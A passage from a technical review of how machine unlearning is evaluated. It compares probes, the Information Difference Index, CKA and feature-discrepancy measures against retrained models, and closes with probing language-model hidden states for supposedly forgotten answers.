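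How a probe is trained also affects its score. Yong and colleagues used all the training data too, but trained their probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate. It reached 45.1% on a retrained model, far below Gao and colleagues' figure. The two groups also trained their networks differently, which may explain part of the gap. Probe scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

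A linear probe can also miss information, because it finds only what a weighted sum of the activations can separate, and most experiments apply it only to the last hidden layer. If an unlearning method mixes the forgotten class with the others in that layer, the probe's accuracy will drop even if an earlier layer still separates them.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues designed the Information Difference Index (IDI) to cover several layers and to include the comparison with retraining. Let Y equal 1 for an image in the forget set and 0 for an image in the retain set, and let Zₗ be the activations of layer l. With I for mutual information and the superscripts u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

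IDI = Σₗ [I(Zₗᵘ; Y) − I(Zₗʳ; Y)] / Σₗ [I(Zₗᵒ; Y) − I(Zₗʳ; Y)].

The index is 0 if the unlearned model's layers hold as much information about Y as the retrained model's, and 1 if they hold as much as the original's. A negative value means the unlearned model's layers hold less than the retrained model's, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it keeps the original model's layers.

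Nobody can compute the mutual information of hundreds of activations directly, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it by training two small functions, called critics. One critic, f, turns an image's activations into a vector. The other, g, holds two adjustable vectors, one for Y = 0 and one for Y = 1. For a batch of N images with activations z₁, …, z_N and labels y₁, …, y_N, training maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(f(zᵢ) · g(yᵢ)) / ((1/N) Σⱼ exp(f(zᵢ) · g(yⱼ))) ].

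This quantity, called InfoNCE, is large when each image's vector fits its own label better than it fits the labels in the batch on average. It is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the gap between them shrinks as the critics improve and the batches grow. To build f for layer l, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to that layer, reset the later layers to random weights, add a linear layer, and train the reset layers and the linear layer. Each layer therefore needs its own training run.

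To save time, Jeon and colleagues use only the last few blocks of layers. They explain in the extended version of their paper that these are the last two blocks for ResNet-18 and the last three for the deeper ResNet-50, because the original and retrained models barely differ in earlier ones. The index takes under five minutes to compute for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

For one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, Jeon and colleagues report an IDI of 0.936 for SalUn, 0.830 for random labelling, 0.334 for NegGrad+ and −0.056 for SCRUB. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.014 for each method. The methods rank in roughly the same order as in the probe results. SalUn and random labelling kept most of what distinguishes the class, and SCRUB kept about as much as retraining does.

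The label Y contains only about 0.47 bits of information when the forget set is one class in ten. The image fully determines Y, so if a layer gives different images different activations, those activations also determine Y, and no information is lost in the strict sense. A retrained network could therefore hold as much information about the forgotten class as the original. The estimates differ because critics with limited data and training can recover the label more easily from some activations than from others. In practice, IDI resembles the score of a nonlinear probe, on a scale from the retrained model to the original.

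IDI has other blind spots:

- It depends on a single yes-or-no label. It shows whether the activations separate forgotten images from retained ones, but not whether they hold details of a particular image. If the forget set consists of several classes, it doesn't show whether the activations distinguish these from one another.
- It adds up the layers before comparing them, so an excess in one layer can cancel a deficit in another.
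- It can reach 0 through damage. A network with random weights and no training scored −1.281 on CIFAR-10, so a method that gradually wrecked the original model would pass through 0 on the way. On ImageNet, one method discards the last ten layers and trains them again on the retain set. It scored −0.051, but its test accuracy was 65.8%, ten points below the retrained model's. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn against using IDI alone.

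The index also needs a retrained model, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. Jeon and colleagues suggest using another well-unlearned model as the reference instead. Changing the reference only shifts and rescales the scores, so the methods stay in the same order, but 0 no longer means equivalence to retraining. When the reference is the method that retrains ten layers, SCRUB's score on CIFAR-10 rises from −0.056 to 0.217.

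When the forget set is a random selection of images from every class, the yes-or-no label Y is of little use, because the forgotten images resemble the retained ones. Here, Jeon and colleagues replace Y with the image's class and measure the information on the forget set alone. The index then compares how easily the critics can recover the correct class of the forgotten images from each model's activations.

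Jeon and colleagues applied the index to models that had to forget 500 random images from each class of CIFAR-10. SalUn scored 0.861, close to its result for a whole class, but random labelling scored 0.084 and SCRUB 0.322. A method's score on whole classes therefore does not reliably predict its score on random images. Head distillation again scored 1, although it mislabelled 3.6% of the forgotten images, close to the retrained model's 3.9%. Because the retrained model makes so few mistakes on these images, the denominator of the index reflects a fairly small difference. Even when applied to random images, the index does not measure whether the activations reveal that a given photograph was in the training data.

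### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no labels and no training. Put one network's activations in a matrix X with a row for each input, and the other's for the same inputs in a matrix Y, and subtract each column's average from that column. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are then the two networks' centred Gram matrices, and

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same up to a rotation and a uniform change of scale.

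Because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, it can miss a small but perfectly readable signal. Suppose a network gives four images the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the second number shows whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Another network gives the same first numbers, but its second number is always 0, so the class cannot be read from the activations. The CKA between the two networks is still 0.99995.

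CKA can also drop when a linear probe can read exactly the same things from both networks' activations. For example, if a third network multiplies the second number by ten, its CKA with the first network is only 0.71.

The choice of inputs matters even more. Yong and colleagues compute one CKA score on the forget set and another on the retain set. When the forget set is a single class, subtracting the average removes the position of the class as a whole, so the score reflects only how the images are arranged within the class, such as which airplanes lie close to which other airplanes. It does not measure whether the airplanes as a group lie apart from the birds and ships.

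The result also depends on which layer is measured. Yong and colleagues examined four layers of ResNet-18. In the first three, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. The methods' scores differed clearly only in the last hidden layer.

A CKA score also depends on the reference model. Yong and colleagues compare an unlearned model with retrained models, so a higher score is better. *Erase at the Core* compares it with the original model and treats a lower score as better. On an ImageNet task with 100 forgotten classes, the paper's retrained model had a CKA of 0.862 with the original on the forgotten classes' test images, so retraining changed the arrangement of their activations only moderately. SCRUB scored 0.526 and random labelling scored 0.034. Random labelling had also cut the network's accuracy on retained training images from 80.0% to 9.6%, so a score far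 below the retrained model's indicates a large change to the network rather than thorough forgetting.

### SCRUB: the same as retraining, or not

When SCRUB is used to forget one class of CIFAR-10, the resulting model can look almost identical to a retrained model or quite different from it. The first and last rows of the table come from Yong and colleagues, and the middle two come from Jeon and colleagues.

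| Measure | Original | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy on forgotten class | 98.2% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| IDI | 1 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Attack on activations, success rate | 99.98% | 99.43% | 94.89% |
| CKA with retrained models, on forget set | 0.580 | 0.517 | 0.800 |

SCRUB matches retraining when measured by the probe and IDI, but it is further from the retrained models in CKA than the original model was before unlearning.

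This is partly because the measures concern different properties. The probe and IDI depend on whether the forgotten class is separate from the others, while CKA on the forget set depends only on how the images within that class are arranged. Yong and colleagues also measured how the average activations of the forgotten class moved during unlearning. SCRUB moved them in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.925. The average for the airplane images therefore ended up roughly where retraining would have put it, but the individual images were arranged differently around it.

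SCRUB's loss may explain this. A retrained model has never learned what an airplane is, so it presumably places each airplane photograph near whichever known class it resembles, such as birds or ships. For forgotten images, SCRUB's loss only pushes the outputs away from the original model's, without specifying where each image should go instead.

Differences in scale may also contribute, as in the example where one coordinate grew tenfold. Yong and colleagues repeated their comparison with SVCCA, which first reduces each network's activations to their main directions and is then less sensitive than CKA to how strongly the activations vary along each one. The unlearned models looked more similar to a retrained model under SVCCA than under CKA, but two independently retrained models looked less similar to each other, which is why Yong and colleagues prefer CKA.

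The IDI and CKA scores come from different networks. Each group trained its own original model and chose its own settings for SCRUB, so some of the disagreement between the scores could come from differences between the models. Such differences can't explain the disagreement between the probe and CKA, because Yong and colleagues measured both on the same network.

An attacker trained on SCRUB's activations picked out forgotten images almost as well as one trained on the original model's, and better than one trained on the retrained model's. This result deserves less weight than the others because the attack's success rate varied widely on a network with random weights (53%, with a standard deviation of 41 points) and was the same for the original and retrained models on CIFAR-100 (53%).

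Whether SCRUB succeeded depends on the aim. The probe and IDI indicate that it did if the aim is for the unlearned model's activations to separate the class no better than a retrained model's do. If the two models should be equivalent, the CKA score is evidence that they aren't. But a low CKA score isn't evidence that information about airplanes remains, because any other change to the arrangement of the activations would also lower it.

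### The same index in two laboratories

The other large disagreement is between two sets of IDI scores for COLA, a method that Jeon and colleagues proposed alongside the index. COLA packs the activations of each retained class tightly together, so that the forgotten images merge into the retained clusters. Jeon and colleagues report scores close to 0 in all their main class-forgetting tests, but *Erase at the Core* reports 0.867 on ImageNet. The first three columns of the table are from Jeon and colleagues, and the last two are from *Erase at the Core*, which reports absolute values.

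| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | ImageNet, 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLA | 0.010 | −0.038 | 0.040 | 0.744 | 0.867 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.339 | 0.517 | 0.577 | 0.702 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.529 | 0.343 | 0.873 | 0.421 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 0.467 | 1.002 | 0.927 | 0.508 |

The number of forgotten classes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It rises from 5 to 100 between the two ImageNet tests, and Jeon and colleagues found that many methods score worse as the number grows. But COLA still had the lowest IDI of the methods they compared when they removed 20 classes of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-18, and *Erase at the Core* reports an IDI of 0.744 after removing only 10 classes from a ResNet-50. The choice of layers is also an unlikely cause, because *Erase at the Core* follows the original procedure and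 uses the last three blocks of ResNet-50.

Differences in tuning are a more plausible explanation. In the five-class ImageNet test, COLA's accuracy on test images was 76.2%, slightly above the retrained model's 75.9%. In the 100-class test, its accuracy on the retained classes was 73.8%, nearly four points below the retrained model's 77.6%. COLA evidently worked less well in the second test, even by ordinary accuracy. Its settings may not have suited the larger forget set, or the method may fail when so many classes have to merge into the others at once. Testing both forget sets, with the settings tuned separately for each, could distinguish these explanations.

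The absolute values are also ambiguous. An IDI of +0.867 would mean that COLA had left most of the information in place, while −0.867 would mean that it had removed far more than retraining does. *Erase at the Core* treats distance from 0 in either direction as a failure, so the sign doesn't affect its ranking, but it is needed to diagnose the failure. COLA's CKA with the original model was 0.893, slightly above the retrained model's 0.862, which suggests leftover information, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. SalUn's 0.421 in that test is ambiguous too. It could reflect damage instead of remaining knowledge, because SalUn had cut accuracy on retained training images from 80.0% to 39.8%.

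## The retrained model as the standard of forgetting

If the aim of forgetting a class is to undo the effect of training on it, a probe of the activations should get the same score as it would on a network that was never trained on that class. This score is usually far better than chance. Chance would be the right score only if the aim were to remove every trace of the class from the activations.

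### What a probe finds in a retrained model

Gao and colleagues ran their linear probe on both retrained and unlearned models. The table shows the probe's accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Classes forgotten | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 94.0% | 67.3% |
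| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 66.1% | 30.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues attribute the high scores to transfer, meaning that the features a network learns for some classes also help to separate others. A network trained without airplanes still learns about wings from birds and metal hulls from ships, and a new readout can combine these features to detect airplanes. The other rows fit this explanation. Scores are lower when more classes are missing, and the ten classes removed from CIFAR-100 made up two whole groups of related classes, so each forgotten class was removed along with the classes most similar to it.

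For one class of CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained model than on the original, which transfer alone doesn't explain. A likely reason is that the retrained model has already fitted the probe's training images from the other 99 classes. Most of what the probe still has to learn therefore concerns the forgotten class, and it may draw a boundary that favours that class. That would make it less accurate on the other classes. The retrained model's own readout was right on 76.0% of the retained test images and the probe on 74.1%, a loss of about 190 images out of 9,900, whereas the forgotten class has only 100 test images. With the nearest-mean classifier, the retrained model scored 70.4% on the forgotten class, below the original's 75.0%. Results for a single class are erratic, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model did worse than the original with the probe and better with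 the nearest-mean classifier.

A method that reduced the probe to chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore leave it more than 60 points below its score on the retrained model. The method would also have to disturb features that the network learned from birds and ships, which are not among the classes to be forgotten.

### Four standards

Researchers judge activations by at least four standards, and a network can meet one of them while failing the others.

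One standard is to match the features of a retrained model. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, require that

K(P_u, P_r) < ε,

where P_u is the distribution of the unlearned model's final activations over the whole training set, P_r is the same distribution for the retrained model, K is a distance between distributions and ε is a tolerance. Taken literally, the condition is too strict in one respect and too loose in another. The usual distances depend on the axes, so two retrained models whose activations differ by a rotation can fail it. On the other hand, the distribution records how often each activation vector occurs and not which image produced it, so a network that exchanged the activations of birds and ships could pass. In practice, Le and colleagues use CKA, which ignores rotation and compares the networks image by image.

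Another standard is to fall within the spread of many retrained models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define a quantity called ProbeGap for this purpose. They choose a kind of probe in advance and train several models from scratch on the retain set with different random seeds. If Rₗ(f) is the probe's score on layer l of model f, and R̄ₗ is its average over the retrained models, then

ProbeGapₗ(f) = |Rₗ(f) − R̄ₗ|.

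Researchers report the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' scores, along with the range of the retrained models' scores. They do this for every layer because information could remain hidden in a layer that nobody probes. The score can be the accuracy of a new readout on the forgotten class, or how well a linear probe distinguishes forgotten from retained data.

*Erase at the Core* uses a different standard, distance from the original model, which it measures with CKA. The main advantage of this standard is that it doesn't require a retrained model.

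The most demanding standard is to remove all information about the target from the activations h(x). Let Y be the fact to hide, such as whether an image shows an airplane. No probe in a chosen family should predict Y better with the activations than without them. If the family contains every possible function, the mutual information I(h(x); Y) must be zero. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that methods for erasing concepts from activations may guarantee erasure only against a limited family of probes, such as linear classifiers.

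For privacy, retrained models are the right comparison, because a deletion request concerns only the influence of the person's own data. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that if the model did not memorize the examples, leaving it unchanged already approximates retraining. This correct result would count as a complete failure if unlearning were measured by distance from the original model.

The retrained model is harder to use as a standard for hazardous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues propose comparing against a model trained without any example of the concept, which makes sense only if the concept corresponds to a well-defined part of the training data. A general ability such as edge detection comes from so many examples that there is no natural subset to leave out. Even where the subset exists, the retrained model may be too lenient a standard. The CIFAR-10 model was trained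 without any airplanes, yet a new readout still recognised 77% of them. If a model trained on ordinary biology could pick up a dangerous method as easily, removing the information from the activations completely would be a better goal than matching the retrained model.

### When the retrained model loses

The standards give different rankings in the ImageNet results of *Erase at the Core*. The retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.862. The paper's own method reached 0.387, which *Erase at the Core* presents as the best result among the methods that kept reasonable accuracy. If the ten methods are ranked by how close they come to the retrained model's 0.862, the paper's method is eighth. Its score of 0.387 is strong evidence that it does not match the retrained model, though even a score of 0.862 would not have proved a match, because two networks can be equally similar to the original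 and quite unlike each other.

The same method came very close to the retrained model on IDI, with an absolute value of 0.051. The paper then combines nine measures into one score, their harmonic mean, with CKA entered as 100 minus its percentage. It gives no combined score for the retrained model, but applying the same formula to that model's figures yields 57.3. The paper's method scored 85.8, and three others also scored above 57.3. One of them was SalUn, with 59.6, although it had halved the network's accuracy on the retained training images. The combined score can't measure closeness to the retrained model, which is the ideal outcome, because it ranks a badly damaged network above that model.

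Le and colleagues build the same conflict into their Representation Unlearning Score. It is the harmonic mean of two terms: the CKA on the retain set and a forgetting term. When a retrained model is available, the forgetting term is the unlearned model's CKA with it on the forget set, so higher similarity is better. When there is none, they replace this term with 1 minus the CKA with the original model. Suppose the CKA on the forget set is 0.862, as for the retrained ImageNet model. The substitute term is then 0.138, and even with perfect agreement on the retain set the score is at most

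2 × 0.138 × 1 / (0.138 + 1) = 0.24.

A network with a CKA of 0.387 could score up to 0.76. The substitute therefore does not approximate the version that uses a retrained model, at least when retraining changes the activations as little as it did here.

### Removing more than retraining would

Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard over-unlearning as a fault because it too can be detected. In an extreme case they describe, a developer removes from a layer the k directions in which the forget set departs most from the retain set's average. If the forget set has k examples or fewer, their activations all become exactly the retain set's average, and the layer holds nothing about their content. But a photograph that the network has never seen will almost never have exactly those activations, so anyone who can read the layer can pick out the deleted examples.

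Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) make a similar case about outputs in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. They argue that forgetting should make an example indistinguishable from unseen data, which is different from making the model worse on it. For the forgotten images, their method sets the model's target to the average prediction that the original model makes on held-out images of the same classes. Their experiments concern individual images and test outputs rather than activations, but the reasoning applies to both when the aim is privacy.

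Gao and colleagues take the opposite view for whole classes. Since the retrained model already contains the transferable features, they think other methods could "outperform" it by leaving less for a probe to find. One of their methods reduced the probe's accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% after retraining. The network's accuracy on the other nine classes was 91.8%, about three points below the retrained model's. Despite that loss, the method is progress for someone who wants to stop others from rebuilding an airplane detector. But if the goal is to undo the effect of training on airplanes, the 46-point difference in probe accuracy from the retrained model is an error.

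Whether a network appears to have forgotten too much or too little can depend on the measure. *Erase at the Core* tested its method without the auxiliary modules it normally attaches to intermediate layers. The IDI was −0.233, which the paper interprets as too much forgetting. Yet the CKA with the original network rose from 0.387 to 0.631, which indicates less forgetting by the paper's other standard.

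Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3 and compared the results with five retrained models. Almost every method reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods stayed within the retrained models' range on every probe. A new readout relearned the digit better after gradient-based methods than it could from the retrained models' activations, while edits that remove directions produced results below the retrained range.

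A test that requires a model to fall within the range of five retrained models has a one in three chance of rejecting a sixth retrained model, because the sixth is as likely to be the highest or the lowest as to take any other place in the order. With several probes, a retrained model would often fail at least one, and a fair test has to allow for this.

### A population of ten retrained models

In their CIFAR-10 study, Yong and colleagues allow for differences among retrained models by using ten of them as the reference. They compared every pair to measure how much the models differed. They then drew ten models at random from this set, with repeats allowed, computed an interval from the pairs in the sample, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. This technique, called the bootstrap, shows how much the interval depends on which models were in the set.

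For each unlearned model, Yong and colleagues calculated the share of the 10,000 intervals that did not contain its score. A share of at least 95% counts as a detected mismatch, at most 5% as no sign of one, and anything in between as inconclusive. Only a detected mismatch is informative, because a model that passes may still differ from retrained models in ways the measure misses. They therefore don't accept a pass as proof of forgetting or a guarantee of privacy.

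Six measures compare the unlearned model's activations with those of retrained models. Two are the CKA on the forget set and on the retain set. Two more measure how closely the direction in which unlearning moved the activations matches that of retraining. For a set of images, let Δ_u be the average activation vector of the unlearned model minus that of the original, and Δ_r the same difference for a retrained model. The measure is the cosine of the angle between Δ_u and Δ_r. The last two are the forget-set CKA computed along the direction Δ_r alone and with that direction removed.

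The table gives the first four. The held-out model is an eleventh retrained model, used to check the procedure. POUR-P removes one direction from the final activations, and POUR-D trains the network to imitate the result.

| Measure | Interval for retrained models | Held-out retrained | SCRUB | POUR-P | POUR-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, forget set | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.517 | 0.627 | 0.630 |
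| CKA, retain set | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.819 | 0.915 | 0.891 |
| Cosine, forget set | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.925 | 0.816 | 0.849 |
| Cosine, retain set | 0.439 to 0.654 | 0.543 | −0.280 | 0.401 | 0.064 |

The held-out model showed no sign of a mismatch on five measures. It was inconclusive on the sixth, the cosine on the forget set, where it fell outside 18% of the intervals. Six of the seven unlearning methods showed a mismatch on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, showed a mismatch on four and was inconclusive on the two retain-set measures. On the forget set, the two versions of POUR came closer to the retrained models than any other method, but their CKA rose less than a quarter of the way from the original model's 0.580 to the held-out model's 0.800.

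POUR-P's near miss on the retain set is only weak evidence in its favour. The original model's CKA on that set was 0.916, which is already inside the interval, so a method can score well there by leaving the activations for the retained images unchanged.

Yong and colleagues emphasise that most methods agree with retraining in direction on the forget set and disagree on the retain set. A change of random seed would explain this asymmetry more simply than a failure to forget. The average activations of the original and of two retrained models form a triangle, and the cosine between the two retraining shifts is the cosine of the angle at the original's corner. If all three corners are equally far apart, this angle is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5, close to the middle of the retain-set interval. So on retained images, the original may be no further from a retrained model than two retrained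 models are from each other, and the shift would mostly reflect the new seed. A method that starts from the original's weights would not be expected to reproduce such a shift. On the forget set, a cosine of 0.956 corresponds to an angle of 17 degrees. The retrained models there are much closer to each other than to the original, so the direction reflects the missing class.

The forget-set CKA is therefore the stronger evidence, and all seven methods fell outside its interval. Yong and colleagues saw similar gaps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, in a larger network and in one with a different architecture. But they compared each of those models with only one retrained model and do not treat the results as calibrated tests.

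### Deletion can require new features

Removing the features that the original model learned from the forget set does not always produce the retrained model. Dolgova and colleagues prove this by constructing a case in which a model retrained without a tiny part of the data learns a feature that the original model never had.

Each input in the example consists of a number s, the shortcut, and a pair of numbers z̃. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random signs, +1 or −1. The label y is also +1 or −1, and c is a positive constant.

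| Group | Share of the data | Label y | Shortcut s | Pair z̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 1 − ε | z₁z₂ | cy | √ε (z₁, z₂) |
| Forget set | ε | −z₁z₂ | cy | √(1−ε) (z₁, z₂) |

The shortcut gives away the label in both groups. The pair also determines it, but only through the product of the two signs, a pattern known as XOR: in the retain set y is +1 when the signs agree, and in the forget set it is +1 when they differ. The network is

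f = as + ½(u·z̃)² − ½(v·z̃)²,

where a is an adjustable number and u and v are adjustable pairs. The first term can use the shortcut. The two squares can together express the XOR pattern, because (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂. Training starts with a = 0 and with u and v equal and small, so the squares cancel at first.

How strongly training pushes the network towards XOR depends on the average of y times the product of the two numbers in z̃. This product is εy in the retain set and −(1−ε)y in the forget set, so over all the data the average is

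(1 − ε)·ε − ε·(1 − ε) = 0.

The groups cancel exactly, so u and v never change in the original model, and it learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the average is ε, and u and v start to grow. Their growth is proportional to their size, so for a given amount of gradient they grow exponentially, while a grows only linearly. XOR may be slow to start, but it eventually overtakes the shortcut.

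Dolgova and colleagues measure the strength λ of each feature by how much the activations vary along its direction. In their first theorem (4.1), they show that the XOR feature's strength is exactly zero throughout the original model's training, and that under retraining the ratio λ_shortcut/λ_XOR tends to zero. The theorem holds for any ε between 0 and ½, so the forget set can be an arbitrarily small share of the data.

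The second theorem (4.2) concerns random labelling, with or without simultaneous training on the retain set. In both versions the ratio tends to (1−ε)/(2ε) instead of zero. If the forget set is 1% of the data, this limit is 49.5, so the shortcut still dominates however long the method runs.

According to the third theorem (4.3), gradient ascent does better but is slow. Raising the loss on the forget set weakens the shortcut, and because XOR has the opposite sign there, it also pushes u and v in the direction that retraining would. Suppose the original and retrained models each train for a time T, and let τ(T) be the time gradient ascent takes to reach the retrained model's ratio of strengths. For any ζ between 0 and 1, the limit of τ(T)/T is at least 1 − ζ if the starting values of u and v are small enough or the shortcut is strong enough. Gradient ascent then saves almost no time over retraining,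 because a confident model has a nearly flat loss and undoing the shortcut takes about as long as building it did.

The example is artificial because the cancellation depends on a precise choice of scales and the forget set's pairs, though few, have a large influence. With ε = 0.01, they are about ten times as large as those in the retain set. The example proves that deletion can require new features, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

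### Measuring the missing features

To find out what happens in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues looked inside the models from the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier. Each of the 20 forgotten classes came from a different group of related classes. They used 20 networks of each kind, trained with different seeds. They needed a measure that could distinguish between features that a method failed to recover and features that it should have removed.

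For each network, they find the main directions along which the activations vary over a set of inputs, and record how each input responds along each direction. They group similar response patterns from the 20 networks into clusters. Each cluster t counts as one feature, with an average pattern c_t and an average strength w_t. They then look for the best match to c_t among the patterns of the networks under test. If its correlation with c_t is ρ_t, the penalty for that feature is

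d_t = √(1 − min(1, ρ_t/γ)²),

where γ is the correlation at which a match counts as complete. The feature discrepancy combines the penalties, weighted by strength:

D = √(Σ w_t² d_t²) / √(Σ w_t²).

For example, if retrained models have two features with strengths 4 and 3, and an unlearned model has the first but nothing like the second, then D = 3/5 = 0.6. Swapping the two groups measures the features in the unlearned models that retraining would not have produced. The measure is lenient because a feature counts as present if even one of the 20 unlearned models has it, and a well-matched feature adds nothing to D even if its strength is wrong.

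Retraining removed some of the original model's features and added new ones in similar amounts, so the artificial example has a counterpart in practice. None of the eight methods produced features close to the retrained model's on the forgotten classes. Some barely changed the original features, while others changed them greatly without bringing them close to the retrained model's. The same pattern appeared in a convolutional network, on a dataset of house numbers, and with smaller forget sets.

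The missing features matter when someone reuses the network, as in the test on flower species. The table compares each model's accuracy in that test with how much of the retrained models' features the model lacked on the flower images.

| Model | Missing features (D) | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 90.3% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7% |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7% |
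| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.5% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4% |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.4% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.0% |
| Random labelling | 0.160 | 75.5% |

Accuracy falls as D rises, with NegGrad+ as the clear exception. The measure shows that most of the methods destroyed or failed to build features that a retrained model would have had and that are useful for classifying flowers. It does not track forgetting here, since the original model, which has forgotten nothing, comes second.

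In a second experiment, on the forgotten classes themselves, Dolgova and colleagues trained a new readout on the retain set and half of the forget set, then tested it on the whole forget set. Models whose features differed more from those of the retrained models, counting both missing and surplus features, generally differed more in accuracy too. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate cluster, as one would expect of networks that still hold most of what they learned about the forgotten classes.

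These are correlations, so Dolgova and colleagues also changed the features directly. They added the missing retrained features to an unlearned model's activations in four increasing amounts, training a new readout each time. For SalUn, this recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a dataset of pets, while adding random features did not. In the experiment with half of the forget set, they also removed the surplus features, and the gap from retraining shrank considerably. Removing the same features while adding random ones also helped, but less, so both changes seem to matter. The experiment identifies what the unlearned networks lacked, but the added features came from models that had already been retrained, so a developer who wanted to avoid retraining would need another way to find them.

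## What remains in the hidden states of language models

An image classifier answers in one step and has a separate readout vector for each class, so rotating that vector is enough to remove the class from the outputs. A fact in a language model has no readout vector of its own, because the same tokens appear in the answers to many questions. If the readout could no longer produce the tokens that spell "2005", the model would get every question with that answer wrong.

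A language model builds up its answer gradually. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every token has a list of activations. Each layer reads this list, draws on the lists of earlier tokens, and adds its own contribution. After the last layer, the readout turns the newest token's activations into a score for each possible next token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Unlearning could therefore interfere where the model recognises the subject of a question, where it retrieves the answer, or only where it puts the answer into words.

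*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations for the same input before and after unlearning, in five languages. The cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers and dropped sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves the encoding of the knowledge largely intact. This may be true, but the similarity alone doesn't show it. The earlier layers may never have held the answer, and a retrained model might resemble the original there too, as one did in the earlier layers of ResNet-18. Testing whether the answer is still present requires trying to read it from the activations.

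Most experiments use one of three benchmarks:

- For TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each, which a model first learns and then partly has to forget.
- MUSE tests whether a model can still recite, or answer questions about, news articles and books that it should have forgotten.
- WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

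### Reading an answer from every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for forgotten answers with what they call generative probes. For each unlearned model and each layer, they copy the model's readout, attach the copy to that layer's activations, and train it on 80% of the forget-set questions while the rest of the network stays fixed. If q is the question, aₜ the answer's t-th token and Rₗ the activations of layer l, training minimises

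−Σₜ log P(aₜ | Rₗ(q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)),

averaged over the training questions. The new readout then answers the other 20% in its own words, one token at a time.

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | 400 questions about 20 authors | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE (news) | Llama 2 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Continue 100 articles; answer 100 questions | Overlap with the true words |
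| WMDP (biology) | Zephyr 7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | WMDP questions without the answer choices | Rating by another language model |

GradDiff is the counterpart of NegGrad+ for language models. SimNPO simplifies NPO, and SAM is a form of NPO designed to resist relearning. RMU changes the activations directly.

On TOFU, the probes recovered more from the hidden layers of almost every unlearned model than appeared in its answers. On the news articles, they recovered a significant amount of verbatim text from several layers. On questions about the news, probes of the final layers did better than the models' outputs with every unlearning method. In biology, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO left almost nothing in the models' answers, but the probes still recovered substantial content.

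One of the news questions asks in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. After NPO, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct answer, 2005. The model gave other wrong years after SimNPO and after SAM, and the probe at layer 28 gave 2005 both times.

Many of these models also still revealed some of the unlearned information in their outputs. On questions about the news, the original model scored 63.7 and the unlearned ones scored between 38.7 and 53.4. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question instead of one, the unlearned models' leakage scores were 83.3 to 93.2, compared with 96.4 for the original. More attempts allow more lucky guesses, but the scores suggest that much of the information was still in the output probabilities. The verbatim task separates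 outputs from activations more clearly. NPO, SURE and SAM reduced the score on that task from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, although GradDiff only reduced it to 22.5.

### What the probe can learn by itself

A generative probe trains on hundreds of correct answers, so some of its output may come from that training. The 400 TOFU questions concern only 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question but do not mention keeping each author's questions together. If the split was random, about 16 of each author's 20 questions were used for training and 4 for testing.

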